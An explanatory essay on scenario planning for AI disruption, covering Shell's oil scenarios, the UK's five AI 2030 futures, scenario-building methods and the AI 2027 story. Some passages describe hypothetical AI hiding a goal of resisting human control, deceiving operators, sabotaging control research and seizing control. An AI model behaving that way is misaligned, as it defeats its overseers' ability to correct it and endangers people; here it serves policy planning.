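# Scenario planning for sudden economic and geopolitical change from AI

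## How scenarios differ from forecasts and stress tests

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can predict the future with confidence. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how events could unfold, then work out what they would do in each. Military strategists, oil companies and governments have used the method since the 1950s. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence too. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for policymakers to plan for.

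People often use "scenario", "forecast" and "stress test" interchangeably. The question of how fast AI will take over office work by 2030 is enough to show how they differ.

A **forecast** states what will happen, or how probable it is, in terms that can later be scored against events. A forecaster might put a 30% chance on AI doing, by December 2030, at least half of the work that British clerical staff did in 2025. The wording has to be precise enough for anyone to settle the question in January 2031. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.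 If AI solves one by then, the first group will score better. But that result alone couldn't show that 30% was unreasonable, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so judging a forecaster takes many settled questions.

A **scenario** is a consistent account of how the future could unfold, presented as possible but not necessarily likely. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) notes that the field has no universal definition, but the usual descriptions stress a coherent set of assumptions about what drives events. In a scenario for office work, insurers might let AI settle routine claims in 2027, and banks and local councils might follow in 2028. Employers stop hiring school-leavers well before they dismiss anyone, so the unemployment figures hardly move until 2029. A reader judges this story by whether each step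 follows from the one before. Because readers soon start to treat a single story as a prediction, planners normally write a **scenario set**, a small group of contrasting scenarios meant to be used together. In a second scenario for office work, liability law and old software might keep most clerks in their jobs.

A **policy stress test** starts with a policy and checks how it would perform in each scenario. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) includes a template in which officials rate each policy option in each scenario as "robust", "modify" or "will not work". Suppose a ministry wants to pay for clerks to retrain for other office jobs. The grants might do well in the slow scenario but fail in the fast one, where those other office jobs disappear too.

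In a **tabletop exercise**, people play decision-makers facing an unfolding crisis. For example, it is March 2029, three insurers have announced 40,000 redundancies overnight, and the people playing the finance ministry, the central bank and an AI company have two hours to agree on a response. The exercise records what they decided, what they wished they had known, and which tasks each thought were someone else's responsibility.

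### From RAND to Shell

After the Second World War, Herman Kahn developed the technique at RAND, which advised the US military, to think about strategic choices. Kahn wrote stories about the future as if people living in it had written them, and called them scenarios. In France, Gaston Berger was developing a similar method called "la prospective". Berger's scenarios were normative, meaning that they described a desirable future to guide public policy (Guivarch and colleagues). Kahn's approach reached business first. He left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to corporations, with the oil company Shell as an early client (Turnbull 2022, *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*). Two Shell planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, joined a 1967 Hudson exercise that looked ahead to 2000 (Andersson 2021, *Ghost in a Shell*).

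Shell at that time planned with a forecasting system that looked six years ahead and assumed what Wack, in *Scenarios* (1985), called a world of "more of the same". Adding probabilities to the forecasts did not solve this problem. In January 1971 Shell's planners completed a probabilistic study of how much producer governments would earn from crude oil. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, recalls in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the study apparently did not allow for oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975.

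Wack's team instead asked what each party in the oil market would want to do. Japan's oil demand was growing by about 20% a year. American natural gas production had levelled off, so imported oil had to meet the growth in US energy demand. The producers had almost no spare capacity left. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it was heading for more revenue than it could usefully spend, so oil in the ground was a better asset than money in the bank. No exporter had both large reserves and a strong need for cash. Wack concluded that a sharp price rise was "predetermined" because its causes were already in place, just as heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin means a flood downstream within days.

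In September 1972 the planning team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In one family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. In the other, enough energy remained available. The team used this second family to show how much luck that would take, with one scenario requiring what the planners called three miracles.

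The embargo came in autumn 1973, two years earlier than Shell's scenarios had assumed, and oil prices quadrupled. The highest price in any scenario in Shell's January 1973 planning book was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson says the price ended up close to the $10–$12 he had privately suggested to Shell's chairman, though this is one participant's memory after fifty years. Shell's operating companies also underestimated the effect on growth and inflation. The scenarios were right about the nature of the break but wrong about its date, size and economic effects. Wack is fairly open about this, and also reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations. The claim that scenarios let Shell foresee the crisis owes much to later management writing, which Andersson describes as mythologising.

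### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A life insurer does not know which customers will die this year, but it can estimate from mortality tables roughly how many will. This is risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. Under deep uncertainty, as Guivarch and colleagues define it following Lempert's earlier work, analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects the main forces, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results. Office automation arguably involves all three problems. Economists dispute whether cheaper clerical work means fewer clerks or more. Those who agree on the mechanism still have little data on its speed. Ministries also value the same result differently, since a fall in office hours is a disaster for one and the purpose of the policy for another.

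Shell's managers routinely risked $5 million or $50 million on exploratory wells, guided by geological theory, comparable rock formations and ways of spreading the risk. An early set of scenarios presented uncertainties without any similar guidance, and Wack reports that the managers could not use them.

Planners disagree about whether probabilities would help. In the school of scenario planning taught at Oxford, a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Ramirez, Lang and colleagues argue in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. Unlike forecasters, they want to dislodge the "ghost scenario", the unexamined picture of the future that executives already have. At Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, the ghost scenario in early 2025 included moderate disruption of employment by AI. Workshop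 groups received cards stating opposite views, for instance that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and had to map a plausible chain of events leading to each outcome by 2040. A 10% probability on the displacement card would have given the executives an easy excuse to ignore it.

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for officials from the UK Government Office for Science, also argues that forecasting models become less reliable as the world changes, because they assume a fixed view of how the whole system works. It advises people running workshops to consider more than what seems likely.

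Those who want probabilities attached to scenarios argue that decisions depend on them. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group that favours scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most strategies work in some and fail in others. Somebody then has to decide which scenarios are likelier. Suppose a wage insurance scheme costs £1 billion to set up, saves £6 billion if office work is automated quickly, and saves nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of fast automation, the scheme pays for itself on average when 6*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above one in six. A minister who funds it on those grounds is assuming that fast automation is likelier than one in six, even if they decline to discuss odds.

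The weak point in this argument is the quality of the probability estimates. Convergence Analysis itself cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risk, experts and forecasters with strong track records debated for months, but their views on AI did not converge. Detailed scenarios are also unlikely to come true in full, because the probabilities of their steps multiply. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a probability of about 11% (0.8^10), and most published scenarios have far more than ten steps. It therefore makes much more sense to assign odds to a broad outcome, such as half of clerical work being automated by 2030, than to a full narrative.

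The case for leaving probabilities out therefore looks strong while a group is writing its scenarios, but weak once it has to divide a budget between them. Even a rough judgement helps then, because the minister only needs to know whether the chance is above or below one in six. Sarma and colleagues take a broadly similar position. They advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", and compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

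### Sudden causes and sudden effects

A **discontinuity** is a lasting change in how a system works, whereas after a disturbance the system returns to its earlier course. The 1973 oil embargo was a disturbance, but it was outlasted by a discontinuity, the shift of pricing power from the oil companies to the exporting states. Scenario writers tend to leave out discontinuities, a habit known as continuity bias.

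The oil shock also shows that gradual changes can have an abrupt effect. Demand, reserves and spare capacity had been moving in the same direction for years before the price jumped within months. AI could produce the same pattern. Firms might automate a few per cent of their claims handling each year, with no technical surprise, until investors decide in a single week that outsourcing companies have no future and sell their shares. A sudden cause could also have a slow effect, if a laboratory makes a large jump in capability and offices take a decade to reorganise around it. Planners who worry about a sudden cause need to watch the laboratories, but the warning signs of a sudden effect after slow change are more likely to be in debts, contracts and investors' expectations.

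Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between take-off and diffusion. Take-off is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, usually because AI does much of the AI research; diffusion is the spread of existing capabilities through the economy. If take-off were fast but diffusion slow, outsiders would see little until companies chose to release what they had. Gradual progress that spread quickly could transform an economy without a jump in capabilities. Whether a jump has occurred can also depend on how progress is measured. The review cites research in which abilities that seemed to appear abruptly under pass-or-fail scoring improved smoothly under a finer measure.

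### Capability, deployment and social effect

Wack could follow oil from the reserves to the price using figures that the industry already collected. With AI the early links are harder to observe, and the later ones run at speeds of their own. Sarma and colleagues, whose April 2026 review language models largely drafted under human direction and checking, separate three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
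- **Deployment:** firms build the ability into widely used products or workflows.
- **Social effect:** the technology measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

The gaps between these stages can be long or short. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment. The review warns against assuming that the historical gaps will hold.

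Much of the disagreement about dates comes from confusing the stages. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median year for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. The review defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

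The measurements that Sarma and colleagues collect are consistent with this. The independent evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own half the time, measured by how many hours a human professional would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The review also cites research on the Danish labour market by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found minimal macroeconomic impact through early 2024. The Danish data end earlier than METR's, and the history of electricity suggests that economic effects would lag even for a technology that later transforms the economy.

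This strains the usual method, in which planners write scenarios, wait to see which one events resemble, and adjust. Sarma and colleagues argue that if capability advances fast enough, the important decisions may come due before the evidence is in. The same problem also makes a scenario with only one date nearly useless. A labour ministry given only "AGI arrives in 2028" does not know when employers will start to use it or when clerks will lose their jobs, and each reader will assume different dates. In RAND wargames in 2024, players' policy recommendations likewise varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

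## Building a set of contrasting futures

Planners can avoid some confusion by first settling which decision the scenarios will inform and how far ahead they will look. They then list the factors that could drive events and pick the few that are both important and uncertain. They combine the possible outcomes of those factors, discard the combinations that could not happen, and write a story for each one they keep.

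The Government Office for Science has built sets of contrasting AI futures twice, in 2023 and 2026, both looking ahead to 2030. The first exercise had a tight deadline because it fed into the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published in 2025, warned that experts had reviewed the scenarios quickly and that parts might soon be out of date. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time then grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

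### The decision and the driving factors

The Government Office for Science wanted its scenarios to give every department a shared baseline, rather than to inform one decision, and left departments to work out what each future would mean for them. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, so it took the technology as given and used only three of the five scenarios. That is a reasonable way to prepare for disruption, but it left the exercise without a future in which AI progress slows.

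The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors and defined each one for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, its 2025 scenario set for policymakers. A "clear front-runner", for example, means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Each factor had to be capable of changing a major decision, such as where to direct billions in AI investment.

The team then cut the list to nine by asking what causes what. It dropped job losses because they largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it matters mainly through its effect on other factors, such as the chance of an international treaty. It also dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a global recession, and a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence within a month. Cuts like these are one way a scenario set loses sudden breaks, although an invasion of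 Taiwan did return as an event in one of the finished stories.

The factors that remain should be **critical uncertainties**, meaning that they matter greatly and nobody knows which way they will go. A factor that matters but is fairly predictable belongs in every scenario. The Government Office for Science treats further improvement in AI this way, and disputes only its speed. Its six critical uncertainties in 2026, which group 28 narrower questions, are:

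- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and in which kinds of work.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries can build or use the best systems.
- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly replaces workers or mainly helps them.
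- **Global cooperation:** how far countries agree on rules for AI or compete over it.

The 2023 set had five axes because adoption included labour displacement. The office separated the two after reviewers commented on that set. Planners can now more easily describe a future in which firms use AI heavily but keep their staff, which is hard to place on a combined axis.

### Combining outcomes and discarding the impossible ones

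In 2023 the Government Office for Science gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, making 32 possible combinations. Its staff then used **morphological analysis**, which checks whether each pair of outcomes can occur together, and this left 13 combinations. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so the vote did not measure how likely they thought the scenarios were.

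The 2026 version scores each of six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. That is too many to read, but checking the uncertainties in pairs is manageable. There are 15 pairs, each with 25 possible combinations of scores, so a full check takes 375 judgements. At a minute each, a team could finish in a working day.

Suppose such a team rules out adoption at 1 with labour displacement at 5, reasoning that AI cannot replace large numbers of workers if firms hardly let it act on its own. The other four axes can each take any of five values, so excluding this pair removes 5^4, or 625, combinations.

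The team could easily be wrong. A handful of insurers that run almost entirely on AI might take most of the market from rivals that barely use it. Thousands of clerks would then lose their jobs even though adoption across the economy was still low. In its own notes on how the axes relate, the office warns that uneven adoption could cause significant displacement. A team that overlooked this would lose 625 futures, at every level of capability, security and cooperation, and would not be able to see the gap from the remaining list.

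Those notes also suggest, plausibly, that less secure AI will displace fewer workers because people will supervise it more closely. But a rule barring security scores of 1 or 2 from occurring with displacement scores of 4 or 5 would strike out four pairs and 2,500 combinations. These include Take-Off, the most extreme of the office's five published scenarios, which has security at 1 and displacement at 5. The two occur together there because the leading AI system hides its aims and officials racing against China dismiss the warnings. Planners should therefore strike out a pair only when they cannot think of any story that would connect the two outcomes, not just because the pair seems unlikely.

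Checking factors in pairs can also miss contradictions among three. The Centre for Future Generations treated its nine factors as yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations, and checked some groups of three as well as pairs. It ruled out futures that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral safety agreement, because an American company a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China. This reasoning fails if the front-runner is Chinese. The United States would then have no lead, which fits the definition of a narrow lead as less than a year. The exclusion removed 64 combinations, including every future in which a Chinese company is the clear front-runner and there is no agreement.

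The centre excluded some other futures on grounds of relevance. It left out those in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It focused on misuse because that mattered more to policymakers, and says it did not consider the alternative unlikely. It also ruled out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could already speed up AI research at least threefold. The Government Office for Science included a scenario close to the one the centre ruled out, in which AI progress slows while export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of computing power. Because careful teams can disagree like this, planners should tell readers why they made each exclusion.

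The centre sorted the surviving combinations into about ten groups and drafted a year-by-year story for each. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the set of stories. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers argued for a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings.

### Five futures for 2030

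The Government Office for Science rewrote its 2023 scenarios on the new axes, merged two of them and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. It does not describe sifting through all 15,625 combinations. The lowest and highest scores mark the limits of what it considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. High scores are good for security and cooperation, but a high displacement score means more people lose their jobs.

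| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and specialised data. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and employers limit what it can do alone. A fall in AI share prices reduces UK growth without causing a recession. Most job losses are among junior staff.

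In **Open Frontier**, AI is just as capable, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses get cheap AI and depend less on American suppliers. Criminals get cheap AI too, and their attacks generally outpace the defences. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether.

The next two scenarios also share a level of capability, with AI able to do most of what a remote worker can do. In **Augmented Growth**, laws, social preferences and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In **Transformation Economy**, replacing a worker is much cheaper than employing one, and only half of those replaced find new jobs. Consumers then spend less, which cancels out almost all the expected growth, while much of the profit goes to two American companies. This contrast is the most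 useful in the set because the technology is nearly the same in both scenarios, so a labour ministry can concentrate on what employers, laws and markets do with it.

In **Take-Off**, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls access to them. The leading system has developed a hidden goal of resisting human control, and by then it also runs critical systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment is higher than in a recession.

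The scores are worth checking before reuse, because the annex comparing the old and new sets gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives it a 3.

### Assumptions and gaps in the UK set

None of the five scenarios includes a policy response from the UK government. The Government Office for Science made this a rule so that officials could add a policy to a scenario and see what difference it makes. If a scenario already contained a national retraining programme, nobody could use it to test whether the country needs one. The rule also makes the futures bleaker than they would probably be, since any government would act if unemployment reached recession levels.

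But the rule is hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that the UK belongs to, have agreed on safety standards, and AI has transformed public services. Both would presumably require decisions by the UK government. A department that tested a new safety agreement against this scenario would be assuming part of its own success.

The office acknowledges several other limits. The most important is its general assumption that more capable AI leads to more adoption. In the table, every scenario with capability at 3 or above has adoption at 4 or 5. The set therefore has no future in which AI advances quickly but spreads slowly, even though the office says that restricted access, regulation or workplace culture could produce one, with fewer job losses. A labour ministry would benefit from writing that sixth scenario itself.

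The six axes also leave out some social effects, such as loneliness and changes in education, although the stories touch on them. Shortages of energy and computing power may hold AI back in more futures than the set suggests, and public trust could determine how far people adopt it. METR's figures are one of several sources behind the high-capability scenarios, and they measure software tasks better than messier work. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

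### When two axes are enough

Many planning groups avoid this work by choosing only two critical uncertainties and crossing them to form a two-by-two grid, with one scenario in each quadrant.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the public presentation of its scenarios, opens with two such axes: whether automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single developer dominates or several compete. The centre's five scenarios, each with two endings, do not fit into the four quadrants these axes create. The centre built the scenarios from its nine factors, and the axes help readers navigate them.

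The Plateau scenario has two very different endings that share the same position on the two axes. By 2027, good training data has run short and investors are losing interest. A fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares fall, and people settle into using cheap and helpful tools. In the other, it succeeds, and a rival soon releases an open-weight model that is almost as good. By December 2027, outsiders have removed that model's safeguards, and ransomware hits retailers and local governments. Both endings involve gradual progress spread across many developers, so someone planning cyber defences for a hospital would learn very little from the scenario's position on the axes.

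Two axes are enough when the decision depends mainly on two uncertainties that can vary independently. A ministry budgeting to retrain clerks could use one axis for how fast offices cut jobs and the other for whether other employers are hiring. Who owns the best AI would hardly affect its budget. Two axes also produce only four scenarios, which a planning group could finish in a day and ministers could remember.

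The method works badly when the two factors usually move together, because two of the corners then describe implausible worlds. It can also make very different futures look alike. In the UK set, Transformation Economy scores 5 for adoption and 4 for displacement, and Take-Off scores 4 and 5, so the two sit close together on those axes. But AI systems generally follow instructions in Transformation Economy, while in Take-Off the leading system is deceiving its operators. That difference matters a great deal to a ministry deciding whether AI should run the benefits system, though it may not affect the retraining budget.

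### Adding up influences with cross-impact balances

Morphological analysis checks only whether outcomes can occur together, so it misses cases in which several pressures, none of them decisive, together make a combination unstable. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, was designed for this problem. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, for instance from −3 to +3. Analysts then add up all the scores that act on each state (Ross and Ross, 2026, *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*). A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, or tied for it.

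The rows below describe an invented scenario with fast adoption of AI, falling clerical employment and strict rules on automation. Each row shows how one part of the scenario influences the other factors.

| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption | Jobs falling | Jobs stable | Strict rules | Light rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | – | – | +3 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Jobs falling | +2 | −2 | – | – | +3 | −3 |
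| Strict rules | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| **Total** | **+1** | **−1** | **+2** | **−2** | **+2** | **−2** |

The scenario is consistent, because fast adoption, falling employment and strict rules each have a higher total than their alternative. If light rules replace the strict ones, the scenario becomes inconsistent, because fast adoption and falling employment still give strict rules a total of +2 and light rules −2. Morphological analysis would have kept this new scenario, since no pair of states in it is impossible. Governments do sometimes leave an industry alone while it sheds workers. The total for a state *l* of one factor is the sum of *C*(*i*, *l*) over all the other factors, where *C*(*i*, *l*) is the influence of factor *i*'s current state on *l*.

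The extra information takes more work to produce. Influence runs in both directions, so the UK set's six axes would need 750 scores instead of 375 yes-or-no judgements. Ross and Ross point out that a consistent result can still make a poor story, because factors that balance arithmetically may be hard to justify together in a narrative. The method is also designed to find stable combinations, so it is poorly suited to studying the moment when a system breaks.

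### Two attempts to automate the work

Ross and Ross used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do the scoring by simulating a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which makes about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in each score.

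A program then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. It varied the scores more where confidence was low, and added random shocks. Most paths moved towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Ten simulated stakeholders, among them "Industry" and "Civil Society", compared four of the paths and chose one with little hydrogen, in which climate policy tightened late. Three more simulated experts turned that path into figures for energy models.

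This proof of concept shows that the process can run from beginning to end and leave a record of its reasoning, in this case more than 250,000 words. The published results include no comparison with human experts' scores, so they give little reason to trust the panel's scores. Five experts played by one model may also share its blind spots, even if they debate at length. Ross and Ross suggest having different models play the experts.

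In the chosen path, climate policy tightens in 2045 because the program allowed that factor to change at random between periods, and it happened to change then. Someone who read only the finished story could easily mistake the date for the panel's conclusion.

The second attempt, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), produces sequences of events, whereas the methods described so far mostly produce combinations of outcomes that somebody still has to turn into a story. An analyst lists the actors, what each wants, and what each possible action requires and changes, then sets a maximum number of events. Polyscene finds one story for every different outcome it can reach within that limit. It rejects a story if an actor does something that serves none of its aims, if nothing the organisation cares about changes, or if events end as the organisation already expected. It does not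 rank the remaining stories by likelihood.

The researchers first tried the method on a simplified version of the problem Shell faced in 1972. With a limit of three events, it returned two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' cartel splits and the economy grows. Under a rule that only a united cartel can maintain an embargo, the method excluded stories in which the cartel splits and the embargo continues.

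Abdelwahed and colleagues then set up the situation of 1 January 2021 for China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, with 65 types of action. With a limit of five events, they obtained eight stories. Of the 15 possible pairs of countries, five went to war in at least one story. Three of those wars had happened by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not fight, nor did Russia and the United States. The other ten pairs stayed at peace both in every story and in reality.

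Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But random choice is a weak standard, because the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven. Polyscene itself only narrowed the seven to five. The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a standalone test. Some of the stories are far-fetched. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help.

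A second trial covered four shipping routes, and its stories were less accurate about causes. For the Suez Canal, one story correctly ended with container ships avoiding an open route, as they did from December 2023. In the story, a blockage had diverted the ships before the authorities cleared it, whereas the real ships were avoiding attacks in the Red Sea. Polyscene missed the factory stoppages that followed at Tesla and Volvo because a story needed more than five events to reach them. For the Panama Canal, it again produced the right outcome, a diversion, but with a blockage as the cause instead of drought. It also sent the ships around South America, whereas the shipping company Maersk moved its cargo across Panama by rail. No story could have included this because the researchers had not put a railway in the model.

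## Writing one dated path in detail and checking it against events

Planners can write a single detailed scenario with dates and present it as their best guess, instead of building a set of scenarios. They lose the contrast between futures, but anyone can later compare the scenario with events and see where it went wrong.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known AI story of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 to about 2030. During 2027 AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Unlike the UK and Shell scenarios, *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy".

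### Writing and rewriting the story

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and wrote it again the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

Writing a scenario forwards makes each period start from where the last one ended, but an author who always picks the most likely next event will include too few surprises. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains this in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. It is unlikely in any single month, so the author always leaves it out. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from *AI 2027*'s publication to the end of 2027 is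 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63%. Lifland says the team tried to correct for this but probably still included too few surprises.

The authors also published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, timelines and take-off, which influenced the story to different degrees. They finished most of the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained their reasoning, because moving the whole story by a year would have taken too much work. A mistake in that forecast therefore weakens the case for the date but may not affect the rest of the story.

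### How AI speeds up AI research in the story

By early 2026 in the story, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone, so a year of progress in algorithms takes eight months. The better algorithms produce better AI, which speeds up research further. In March 2027 OpenBrain has AI that outperforms its best programmers, and it has superintelligence within about a year of automating coding.

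This loop speeds up only if AI improves faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes six months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each improvement doubles research speed, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4, so progress accelerates. If each improvement raises research speed by only 20%, the second takes 7.5 months and the third about 9.4, so progress slows. Lifland considers acceleration very plausible on the team's estimates but acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about these feedback loops.

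China steals OpenBrain's model early in 2027, which leaves the Americans only a few months ahead. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. The story's main branch point comes when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

In the ending the authors wrote first and considered more likely, the committee lets the work continue. The AI designs successors that share its goals, and governments give it more and more control because their rivals are doing the same. The AI builds a robot economy that can run without people, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

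The authors wrote this second ending partly to avoid seeming too sure of the first, and also to work out what success would require. They tried to write a version in which the world came through even though a few months were not enough to make the AI safe, but could not find political events that seemed realistic. For planners, that failed draft suggests that a government relying on a last-minute pause would also be relying on the technical problem being easy.

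### Where the date came from

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, but it was not their median, the year by which they thought the chance reached 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 18% and 2029 14%, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

When the team started writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, while Lifland's median for AGI, meaning AI that is superhuman across the board, was about 2031. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post announcing the scenario, explains that the team kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change".

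The authors disclosed this in a footnote, but the year was in the title. When they published new, later medians, several newspapers compared them with the old most likely year, which made the change look bigger than it was. The team objected to the comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, naming the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* among others. The complaint is fair, but the team could have expected people to read a story named after a year as a prediction for that year.

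A prominent date can also cause anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear. Lifland agrees that the title made people focus on timelines more than the team had expected, but thinks many of them moved in the right direction by accepting that AGI could come soon. The team offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, which might have given readers other dates to consider, but Lifland was disappointed with the submissions.

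Other critics attacked the timelines model. It extended METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, with a 45% weight on steady exponential growth, 45% on growth that speeds up, and 10% on growth that slows down. In the version that speeds up, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, an infinite number of doublings fits into 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60 months. At 95% it takes 120 months, so a small change in a number that nobody can measure well moves the date by five years.

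Lifland expects the speed-up, arguing that a system that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, and that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. This argument is about where the curve must end up, and Lifland says it barely depends on past data, but it doesn't establish when the curve will bend.

Peter Johnson pointed out problems with the model, and the blogger titotal later published a long critique that raised others. The authors corrected some of them, including a graph that did not match the model's typical output. Lifland still rejects titotal's view that such exercises have little value, but had not fully trusted the model either. Its median date for superhuman coding was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030.

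### Turning events into a score

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the first nine months of its AI 2027 story with actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading AI company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October. The pace is therefore two months divided by six, or about 0.33.

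The team then used the overall ratio to adjust the dates of later events. In the scenario, the take-off lasts through 2027, or roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives months 32 to 51, which run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, it preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

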